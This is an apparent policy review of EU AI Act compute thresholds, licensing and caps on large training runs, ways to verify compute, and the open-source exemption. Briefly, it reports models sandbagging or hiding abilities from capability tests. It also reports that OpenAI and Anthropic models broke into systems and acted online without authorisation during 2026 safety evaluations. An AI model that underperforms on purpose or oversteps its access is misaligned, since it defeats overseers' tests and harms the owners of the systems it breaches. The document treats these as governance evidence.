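Heim and Koessler expect more capable models to do more harm because many abilities have both good and bad uses, and because people rely more heavily on capable models, which makes failures more serious. Both points are plausible, but the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well their targets can defend themselves. A model that can find flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, and it becomes less dangerous once software companies have used it to repair the flaws. The risk from a model trained with a given amount of compute can therefore change from year to year, even if its abilities stay the same.

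Risk also depends on the type of model. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, although the researchers inferred this from the quality of the videos and the companies' resources. They also searched for biology models of that size and found none. Biden's order set a much lower threshold for biology models. The AI Act has no equivalent threshold, and most biology models are too specialised to count as general-purpose. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they look to other laws to deal with part of the problem.

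### Early measurement and small developers

The claim that compute can be measured early has held up well. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can be confident one to three weeks before the main training run begins that it will cross the threshold. This is an advantage over the alternatives, because no one can test a model's abilities before the model exists.

Outsiders have a harder time estimating training compute. Epoch AI lists 33 models and classes only nine of its estimates as high-precision, with 14 low-precision and ten speculative. A regulator can demand records that Epoch cannot, but until it does, the public often has only a rough idea of which models are above the threshold.

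Training at the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold costs too much for universities and most start-ups. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost in the tens of millions. Small developers will not stay below the threshold indefinitely, because Epoch AI also finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a run that costs $7 million would cost about $3.2 million two years later. Heim and Koessler give falling costs as a reason to raise the threshold over time.

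### A fixed number and a growing list

Epoch AI's researchers believe that 33 models had reached 10²⁵ FLOP by the middle of 2025. They list another 22 that they think fell short but cannot rule out. The count depends on what one treats as a separate model, and Epoch counts Llama 3.1 405B once, however many fine-tuned versions exist. In 2024, developers announced about two models above the threshold each month.

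*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues' projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 had margins of error ranging from 25 to 2,007 models. Raising the threshold only delays the problem. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (plausible range 10 to 80) and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

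The Commission has few people to deal with these models. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If the forecast for 2028 is right, there would be between three and nine models for each staff member. Providers carry out most of the required tests themselves, so the unit need not examine every model in depth, but its staff still have to read what the providers send.

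### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler answer many of these objections by limiting what the threshold is for. In their scheme, when a model crosses it, the regulator should be alerted and the developer should have to study the model's risks. Tests of the model's abilities should then determine which safeguards it needs. A regulator may require some safeguards in advance as a precaution, as long as it can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

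This is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold covers harmless models, because the developer of a harmless model only has to run some tests and show the results. The AI Act is stricter. The provider immediately takes on all the duties for systemic risk and keeps them while the Commission considers its objection. Heim and Koessler still judge that the Act mostly uses compute in the way they recommend.

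Using the threshold only as a first filter is a much weaker answer to the complaint that it misses dangerous models. Later tests can clear a model that the filter caught by mistake, but they cannot identify a dangerous model that was never sent for testing. Better algorithms, distillation and extra computation at the time of use all produce models that the threshold misses. Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, so there is no need to lower the threshold. The Commission does have that legal power, but in practice its use depends on how well the AI Office and its scientific panel monitor models that nobody has to report.

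### The dispute over the number

The study by Erben and colleagues is one of six that the Joint Research Centre published in October 2025. The centre had assembled 15 outside experts to advise on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the studies give their opinions, not the Commission's. Apart from the compute threshold, the experts examined:

- how to decide whether a model is general-purpose;
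- when changes in a modified model's behaviour make it a new model;
- how to identify high-impact capabilities;
- what safety benchmarks can contribute to judging systemic risk, the subject of Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*;
- how to measure a model's reach, or the number of people who use it.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They thought that 10²⁵ would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and they wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They also considered tying the threshold to the frontier, for example by keeping it at a tenth of the largest known training run. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would give a threshold of about 5 × 10²⁵. Such a threshold would adjust automatically,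 but developers could not be sure in advance where it would be, and a leading company could move it by choosing what to disclose.

Frequent review matters more than whether the threshold is raised to 10²⁶. If training compute at the frontier keeps growing fivefold a year, it increases tenfold in about 17 months. A threshold raised to 10²⁶ today would then be as far behind the frontier in 17 months as 10²⁵ is now.

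Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Epoch AI's list includes two models from the French company Mistral, at roughly 1.1 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would release both from the presumption. Epoch gives a numerical estimate for 25 of the 33 models on its list, and the higher threshold would release all of those 25 except Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4.

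Experts including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Act already allows a provider to argue that its model is an exception, so they presumably wanted an easier or clearer procedure. In July 2025 the Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider plans to simplify EU digital law, and it was due to brief the member states that September. Bertuzzi reported that it had still made no commitment by April 2026, and in September 2026 Ansari listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force.

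The Act's wording supports raising the threshold, because its standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the leading models improve. The argument against raising it is that a model's danger does not depend on how it compares with the leading models. GPT-4, which was among the most advanced models in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 would have used more than four times as much compute and benefited from three more years of better methods, yet it would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶. If GPT-4's capabilities warranted scrutiny, the newer model's warrant more, unless society has since become better at coping with such capabilities. The Commission could more easily justify raising the threshold if it first checked a few models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP and found that they add little risk.

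### Other triggers

Lawmakers could use something other than compute to decide which models to regulate. Each of the main candidates makes different mistakes:

| Trigger | Wrongly includes | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large models with harmless abilities; older models | Efficient or distilled models; ability added at the time of use |
| Capability tests | Models trained to do well on the test | Models that hide their abilities or that testers question badly |
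| Developer's revenue | Harmless models from rich companies | Dangerous models from start-ups |
| Number of users | Popular but weak models | New models; models used in-house; downloaded copies |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what the law is meant to regulate, and they would catch a distilled model that a compute threshold would miss. But their results depend on how testers phrase the questions and how much help they give the model, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability. A developer can also train a model to underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Erben and colleagues suggest using a varied set of benchmarks and fixed testing procedures to reduce these problems. Neither step would solve the timing problem, since the results arrive only once most of the training is over.

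Regulators can easily check a company's revenue, and California and New York already combine it with compute. Revenue alone would be a poor guide to danger, because it is a better indicator of whether a company can afford to comply than of whether its model needs attention. Inflection, a start-up founded in 2022, announced a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP the following year, when few companies had trained anything as large.

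The number of users measures how many people a fault or bias could affect. The Joint Research Centre's study of reach proposed it as a key indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. It works well for harms that grow with the audience, such as a widely used chatbot giving everyone the same bad advice. It is a poor measure of the risk from deliberate misuse, because one determined user may be enough to cause the harm. No one can count the users of a model that people run on their own machines.

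Heim and Koessler also discuss "effective compute", which adjusts the amount of arithmetic for improvements in algorithms. In principle, this would correct for the efficiency gains that weaken a fixed threshold. But it requires a reliable estimate of those gains, which researchers lack for the largest models.

Since no trigger is good enough alone, Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, and with user numbers to find the most widely used. The AI Act allows for both through the Commission's power to designate models. If the Commission tests only models above 10²⁵ FLOP, it will correct the threshold's false alarms but not its omissions. It would do better to check published benchmark scores for models below the threshold too, and examine any that perform like models above it. Qwen-2.5 72B would have been a candidate for examination.

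## Licensing, capping and inspecting large training runs

Current laws use compute thresholds to decide who must report, test and secure a model. Some legislators, researchers and campaign groups would also use them to decide who may train a model at all.

### Four demands

A government can require a company planning a large training run to report it, get permission first, or stay under a cap, or it can ban the run.

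The EU already requires developers to report large training runs, as President Biden's order did in the United States. The developer notifies the authority and carries on. The authority gains some time to prepare and a record to check later, but it cannot refuse permission for the run.

Under a licensing rule, a training run may not start until the authority approves it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a reporting rule could grow into a licensing rule. At first the company would only give notice of the run. Later it would also have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear power plant operators must produce. Eventually the regulator would have to approve the run, as regulators already approve rocket launches and certain high-risk biological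 experiments. Belfield would enforce these requirements through the supply of hardware, so that a company that refused oversight could not accumulate the chips needed for a leading model.

Governments can also require permission later, when a model is released. A draft US Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Such a rule lets the regulator judge a finished model, but by then the model already exists on the company's computers.

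A cap leaves the authority no discretion. Nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of compute, however good the safeguards.

The last demand is for a halt to development, which Sanders and Casar propose in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their bill would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the overthrow of humanity. It would also pause all "advanced" AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison. Accounts differ on what would follow the pause. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government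 Permission to Train AI Models*, described a permit that developers would need even to work on such systems, and an agency that could change the threshold and enter data centres. Cappelletti thought the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won control, but Wilkins doubted whether the party's moderates would support it.

The permanent ban depends on what a system can do, so the agency would probably have to use compute as a proxy to enforce it before training ends.

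### Where the proposed limits lie

Researchers have drafted caps in some detail, mostly as parts of international agreements. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight such proposals. Four of them concentrate on verification and leave the limit open. The other four name a figure, and their strictest and loosest caps differ by a factor of a thousand:

| Proposal (2025) | Training forbidden above | Oversight begins at | Limit on a cluster's speed |
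|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | None, but monitoring above 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not specified | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

A cluster is a group of chips that work together. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

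The Swiss universities used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the larger Apertus model. That is six times the limit Scher and colleagues propose, so their agreement would have prohibited the training run. The other three proposals would have allowed it without a licence. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the cap Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. In the EU, exceeding that same threshold only brings extra duties. Miotti and colleagues would let Meta train the model with a licence.

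The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted is the strictest of the eight. It forbids pre-training above 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP. Anyone who owns more than 16 H100s (the number in two ordinary AI servers), or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Cameras and meters would record what the machines did, and inspectors would have continuing access and could rerun a declared job to check that it gave the declared result. If inspectors could not be sure what a machine was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. The agreement also limits chip production and exports, protects whistleblowers, and provides for tracking where AI researchers work.

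Miotti and colleagues would let most of today's industry continue under licence. Developers would need approval before any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and clusters faster than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or roughly 100 H100s, would also need a licence. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities. The proposal includes a register of chip locations, on-site inspectors and a way to switch chips off remotely, but it has no whistleblower protection and lacks the Scher agreement's production limits.

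The speed limit in this second proposal would constrain developers more than the cap would. A cluster at the limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second performs at most 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so its owner would need more than three years to reach the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. That gives inspectors time to notice a forbidden run and stop it. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, so a developer could reach the same cap in about four months.

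Any fixed cap would also have to be lowered as algorithms improve, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude, because it exists to keep some dangerous ability from appearing. Each reduction would extend the cap to smaller developers, who have less money and less reason to expect an inspection. A reporting threshold doesn't have this problem, because regulators can raise it as the leading models advance.

### The case for acting before training ends

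Belfield gives two reasons to think a model could do harm before its release, and so before a government that waits for release would act. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even deploying it, and someone may steal it in the meantime. He reports that in 2024 no AI company had reached level three on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Security has presumably improved since then, but the models have also become more valuable to thieves.

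A third reason, which emerged in 2026, is that a model may do damage while its own developer is testing it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July during an evaluation. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Anthropic disclosed three intrusions during its own safety tests in the same month. In early August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that recent models from both companies had acted on the internet without authorisation during a routine test.

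OpenAI then slowed down voluntarily. It explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. For two weeks in August, it halted its newest models' reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. When it resumed some of that work, it kept its largest planned run on hold. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was moving resources into safety. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) described a further pause in September.

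These incidents are good evidence for oversight before release, but weaker evidence for a licence at the start of a run, because neither OpenAI nor a regulator could have pointed to the abilities that later caused alarm at that stage. They better support approval in stages, where the developer tests the model at set points during training and needs consent to continue. Belfield's plan includes independent tests throughout training, which would serve this purpose.

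### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that a regulator would have to judge a model that does not yet exist. Before the run, it has only the planned compute, the design and some forecasts, and compute is a crude guide to danger. Supporters of licensing can reply that a licence need not rest on a finding of danger. The regulator can ask whether the developer has secured its computers, planned its tests and decided what results would make it stop, all of which the developer can show in advance. Belfield adds that companies already assess risks before such an expensive undertaking, so sharing the assessment would be little extra work. That may be true of the paperwork, but the safeguards can require substantial resources. 刘 reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. This argument for licensing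 also does not apply to a cap, which forbids harmless and dangerous runs alike.

Critics also fear that licensing would protect the companies that already lead. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that central control over computing power invites capture by established firms and abuse by authoritarian governments. Belfield argues that licensing would shut out few small rivals, because only five to ten companies can afford frontier runs. This holds only while the licensing threshold stays near the frontier. If the threshold stayed fixed as chips got cheaper, a newcomer would eventually need approval from officials who had spent years dealing with its larger competitors. Published criteria and a deadline for each decision would reduce the risk of capture but not remove it.

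The harm to research would depend almost entirely on the compute threshold. Two of the proposals would start licensing at 10²⁵ FLOP, which would affect few universities, but a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped Apertus. Ansari cites a warning that thresholds low enough to catch small but dangerous models would disrupt much harmless academic and business work. A government could exempt public research, but a thief could steal an exempt model as easily as a commercial one.

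The hardest objection to answer is that rivals abroad would carry on. The Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale for fear of losing ground to China. Companies reason the same way about each other. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause with competing laboratories, but Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be hard to reach.

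Belfield replies that the countries that control the chip supply have strong bargaining power. Many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies, whereas the sensitive goods in the nuclear trade have six to 59 manufacturers each. Governments could sell the best chips only to countries that supervise their own developers. Ansari is more doubtful. He expects importing countries to resist an arrangement that leaves the United States in charge, and he cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls lead the rival to build its own chip industry sooner. Belfield's plan also does little about chips that a rival already owns.

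A single government can still regulate the firms within its reach, and the objection is weaker against a licence that delays a run by a few weeks than against a cap. The EU could in principle make a licence a condition of access to its market. Whether one member state could impose a licence on its own is a separate question of EU law.

Some American groups have gone to court instead of waiting for legislation. On 12 November 2026, the consumer organisation Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer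 systems. Much of their evidence consists of warnings by the companies' leaders.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes narrower demands by other plaintiffs. Florida asked a court in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, which would in effect require one company to get permission. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight states want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. A court order might come sooner than a statute, but it would bind only the companies in the case, and the judge would have to decide without a specialised agency what counts as a new model and whether anyone was training one.

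### How an authority would know of a run

Neither outside observers nor governments could verify why OpenAI paused. 刘 reports that some observers suspected marketing, while others wondered whether a laboratory might blame safety for a run that had gone badly. Ansari reviews 20 ways of getting better information and rates each as usable now, achievable soon, in need of research, or speculative.

Developer reports are the simplest source of information and are already part of the law. They can cover things that no outside measurement reveals, such as the purpose of a run and the tests planned for it, but they miss whatever the developer leaves out. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on companies' own figures for compute, with no independent technical means of checking them. To allow checks, the developer could save copies of the weights at intervals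 and record the data used in between. An inspector could then repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether the result matched. Researchers have sketched such methods, but nobody has one that is both secure and efficient enough for the largest runs. These methods also would not reveal a run that the developer never declared.

Cloud companies can report on their customers. They already record, for billing, which chips a customer uses, for how long and with what network connections. Software can use signals such as power draw and network traffic to tell AI training from other work, and in one set of experiments it did so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested how well this works when a customer tries to disguise the training. A provider could also count a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold. Ansari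 judges that billing records are ready to be used now and that a duty to verify customers' identities is achievable soon. But each provider sees only its own machines, and a company that trains in its own data centre, as several of the largest developers do, has no provider to report it.

A chip register would cover those companies too, recording each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre to the scrapyard. Ansari thinks a register is achievable soon because so few factories make the chips. He is similarly hopeful about checking a chip's location by having a trusted server send it a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years. A register would record who has the chips and where, but not what they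 compute, and it would start with many existing chips unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch located facilities holding only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large facilities.

Inspections can provide information that a register doesn't. Inspectors can count machines, examine logs, install cameras and arrive at short notice if something looks wrong. Arms control offers long experience of this, notably through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Ansari rates inspections as technically ready now. However, they are laborious, inspectors must know which sites to visit, and periodic visits reveal little about what happens between them. A more demanding audit, designed to catch a company that is actively deceiving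 its inspectors, is not yet practical.

Measures built into chips could in theory give inspectors the continuous record they lack. The H100 already contains counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and the chip's owner can interfere with them. Two stronger designs could physically enforce a cap on computing. The first would place thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Each would have a computing allowance that runs down with use, and the chip would stop working unless an authority renewed its licence. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. The second design puts a separate supervising processor in a sealed case with the AI chip and destroys its secret keys if anyone opens the case.

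None of this exists as a working product for regulators. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use, so a programme that began today would mature between 2032 and 2034. It would not cover chips already sold. A determined state could probably defeat the protection on a single chip in a laboratory, though not on many thousands one by one. Ansari therefore thinks designers should aim to make tampering leave visible traces, which is easier than preventing it. The political difficulty may be worse than the technical one, because whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's computers, and few governments would buy chips on those terms. Requiring several governments to agree before any shutdown might make the idea more acceptable, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

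Whistleblowers can report what machines do not record, such as an instruction to understate the compute or to keep a project out of company records. They are most useful inside companies that look compliant from outside. Five of the eight proposals include protection for them. Connecticut's governor signed a law in May 2026 that protects whistleblowers who work on the most advanced models, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut's AI Responsibility Act Brings New Rules for Developers and Businesses* (2026). A government can introduce such protection quickly and cheaply, but it cannot rely on whistleblowers to expose every illegal run. Someone has to know about the run, recognise that it is illegal and be willing to risk reporting it, which is least likely in a small team or a secret state project.

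Existing tools are probably enough to enforce a national licence that applies to a handful of known companies. Developers would report their training runs, regulators would check those reports through cloud records and inspections, and staff could expose a serious lie. An international cap has to work even when a government wants to cheat, and most of the measures best suited to this still need years of research.

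### Finding hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a cap into three tasks: supervising the chips in known facilities, making sure new chips go only to such facilities, and finding chips that are already elsewhere. They think the first two are manageable. In the worst case, an authority could cut the power to a known site, or governments could halt production at the few factories that matter. Finding hidden chips is the task most likely to fail, and it gets harder as the cap gets lower.

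Satellites can detect large data centres more easily than small ones. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of that size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a shipping container. Electricity records have the same weakness. A utility would notice a load of 10 megawatts, though it could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill, while a load of 100 kilowatts looks like that of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

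A site of 10,000 H100s can perform about 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At that speed it would exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day, a cap of 10²⁵ in 12 days, and a cap of 10²⁷ in more than three years. Real runs are slower, but the ratios between these times stay the same. An authority that relied on satellites could therefore have some confidence in enforcing the highest proposed cap, but very little in enforcing the lowest. This is why Scher and colleagues want to register clusters of more than 16 chips rather than rely on finding large buildings.

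Even the figure of 10,000 is uncertain. It rests on a single study that used public images, so intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. A thorough search of sales records might still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which sets a loose upper limit on the size of any secret cluster. If a register captured every new chip from the day an agreement began, the authority would have to search for hidden stocks only once, and those chips would gradually become obsolete.

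A simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) found that spreading training over many smaller sites would cost more than training in one place but would be feasible above current thresholds.

Rahman's main remedy is the chip register. Evasion of this kind takes more chips in total, so a register covering most of the world's supply would make them hard to acquire unnoticed. If the chips also had to confirm their location, the authority would notice when a large group suddenly stopped doing so. He would have owners register clusters according to their memory as well as their speed. He would also add rewards and protection for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections of suspected sites, scrutiny of company accounts, and ordinary police and intelligence work. He believes these measures together would make such runs detectable again, but expects little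 from monitoring internet traffic or limiting connection speeds. However, his simulation estimates what evasion would cost, not how often these remedies would catch it.

An authority that finds an illegal run must be able to stop it. Belfield proposes that governments halt the run, punish the developer and the data centre according to their responsibility, and refuse them further chips. A government can do this to a company on its own territory. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen when the offender is another state. The main peaceful sanction would be to cut off its supply of chips, but a state with enough hidden chips to finish the run could ignore that for some time.

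## What counts as an open-source model under EU law

The AI Act lets developers decide whether to publish a model's weights, but it spares providers some paperwork if they release a model under a "free and open-source licence". The Act does not define the phrase. The law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act* (2024) noted that this gave the European Commission some flexibility in interpreting it. The Commission published its interpretation in guidelines in July 2025, and critics disagree about whether its criteria are strict enough.

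### The duties that fall away

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* contains most of the exemptions for open-source providers. It requires every provider of a general-purpose model to produce documentation, but lifts part of that duty for open-source models. Article 54 also exempts open-source providers outside the EU from having to appoint a representative there.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
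|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

Lawmakers wanted to encourage research and economic growth, and they assumed that an open release already provides much of the transparency that the documents are meant to create. But people who download a model cannot tell from the weights which texts the developer trained it on, or whether the developer respected authors who opted out. *Recital 104* therefore keeps the copyright policy and the public summary mandatory for all providers. An exempt provider must still cooperate with the Commission and national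 authorities.

The exemption ends at systemic risk because, according to the same recital, openness alone does not justify excusing a provider from the Act's duties when its model could cause large-scale harm. Publishing such a model helps outsiders study it but does not by itself make it less dangerous.

Article 2(12) excludes open-source AI systems, meaning finished products, from the Act unless they are high-risk, involve prohibited practices, or have transparency duties, such as chatbots that must tell people they are talking to a machine. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, concludes that this leaves only minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, which have no duties under the Act anyway. The consultancy inno3's *Open Source and AI* likewise calls the exclusion largely formal. The exclusion does not cover an open-source program that sorts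 job applications, or the provider of the general-purpose model inside that program.

### The Commission's three tests

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells providers to check the licence, how they make money, and what information they publish. A model must pass all three checks to count as open source.

**The licence.** Anyone must be free to obtain the model, use it, change it and pass it on, with or without changes. If the licence withholds any of these rights, the provider loses the exemption. The licence may require users to credit the developer, and to share altered versions on the same terms. The provider may also verify users' identities for security, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. The Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

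- limiting use to research or non-commercial purposes;
- forbidding users to redistribute the model or its components;
- demanding an additional licence from businesses above a certain number of users;
- requiring a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

The guidelines are less clear about bans on dangerous uses. One paragraph allows no restrictions on use except those about credit and sharing terms. A later one lets developers forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and based on objective criteria. This matters for Responsible AI Licences (RAILs), which add about 13 restrictions on behaviour to an otherwise open licence, according to CEPA's *The AI Kill Switch*. A RAIL's ban on causing physical harm would probably be acceptable, but its ban on disinformation is more doubtful because people disagree about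 what disinformation is.

A model does not count as open-source if its provider charges for it, directly or indirectly. This excludes a model that is free for academics but not for businesses, one that users can access only by buying support, and one available only on the provider's own website if that site charges or shows paid advertisements. Requiring personal data in exchange for access also counts as payment, unless the provider uses the data strictly for security. Sales between microenterprises, the EU's smallest category of firm, are exempt.

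The provider may still sell optional extras, including support, plug-ins and a premium version of the model. *Recital 103* is worded more strictly. It denies the exemption to components monetised through "technical support or other services", which, read literally, could exclude a company that sells optional help with a free model. The Commission objects only when users cannot do without the paid service. On personal data, the Commission is stricter than the recital, which also allows processing to improve compatibility or interoperability.

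**Published information.** The provider must publish the weights, a description of the model's architecture, and information on how to use it. The usage information must cover at least the kinds of input and output the model handles, its abilities and limits, and the technical means to build it into a product. The provider does not have to publish the training data or the training code.

### Five releases

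Suppose a company in Toronto trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. The training takes about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula, enough for the Commission to treat the model as general-purpose. The company uploads the weights with a proper description, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and charges nothing. The model passes all three tests, so the company has to provide only the copyright policy and the training summary.

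The company should include the licence itself, because a label on a repository page may not be enough. The licence file and the notices that come with it are what count legally, and *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of models, datasets and the applications built on them, found that permissive labels are often unreliable.

Meta's Llama models fail the first test. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta may refuse. Very few companies are that large, but the Commission lists user thresholds among the disqualifying terms, with no exception for those that affect few companies. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) also withholds the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people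 and companies based in the EU, so the licence does not give everyone the right to use them.

That restriction probably does not take Meta outside the Act. The Commission shifts responsibility to a downstream company only if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market. Meta limits who may build with these models, but it lets companies based elsewhere sell products containing them in the EU. Kimi K3 would fail to qualify as open source for much the same reason as Llama, because larger companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

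A company that publishes its weights freely can also sell access to the model on its own servers and keep the exemption, because customers are paying for hosting and anyone can still download the model and run it themselves. It cannot keep the exemption if it removes the download or reserves the right to be the model's only commercial host. The Commission permits a premium version but does not say whether that version is also exempt. If the company keeps the premium weights private, that version cannot pass the publication test on its own.

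A volunteer who fine-tunes the smaller Apertus model at home normally needs no exemption. A single A100 chip would have to run at top speed for 24 years to reach the one-third threshold at which a fine-tuner becomes a provider. A hobby is also unlikely to count as a commercial activity, and *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide for developers, treats non-commercial development as outside the Act's scope. A company that gives a model away to attract customers could not rely on that exclusion.

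The volunteer still has to follow the licence of the original model. Someone who publishes a fine-tuned Llama 4 must pass on Meta's agreement, display the words "Built with Llama" and start the new model's name with "Llama". Uploading it under an MIT label would not remove Meta's conditions.

A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP cannot qualify for the open-source exemption, whatever its licence, unless its provider rebuts the presumption of systemic risk. Osborne names Mistral Large 2, a French model with downloadable weights, among those over the threshold. Mistral restricts commercial use of the model, so it fails the licence test, but changing the licence alone would not make it exempt. A model below the threshold also loses the exemption if the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

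### The argument over training data

Many open-source advocates think the Commission's tests omit the most important part of a model, its training data. Blankvoort (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, argues that a developer who calls a model open must publish that data, because outsiders can't otherwise inspect what went into the model. With the data, watchdogs could look for illegal material or copyright violations directly instead of inferring them from the model's answers.

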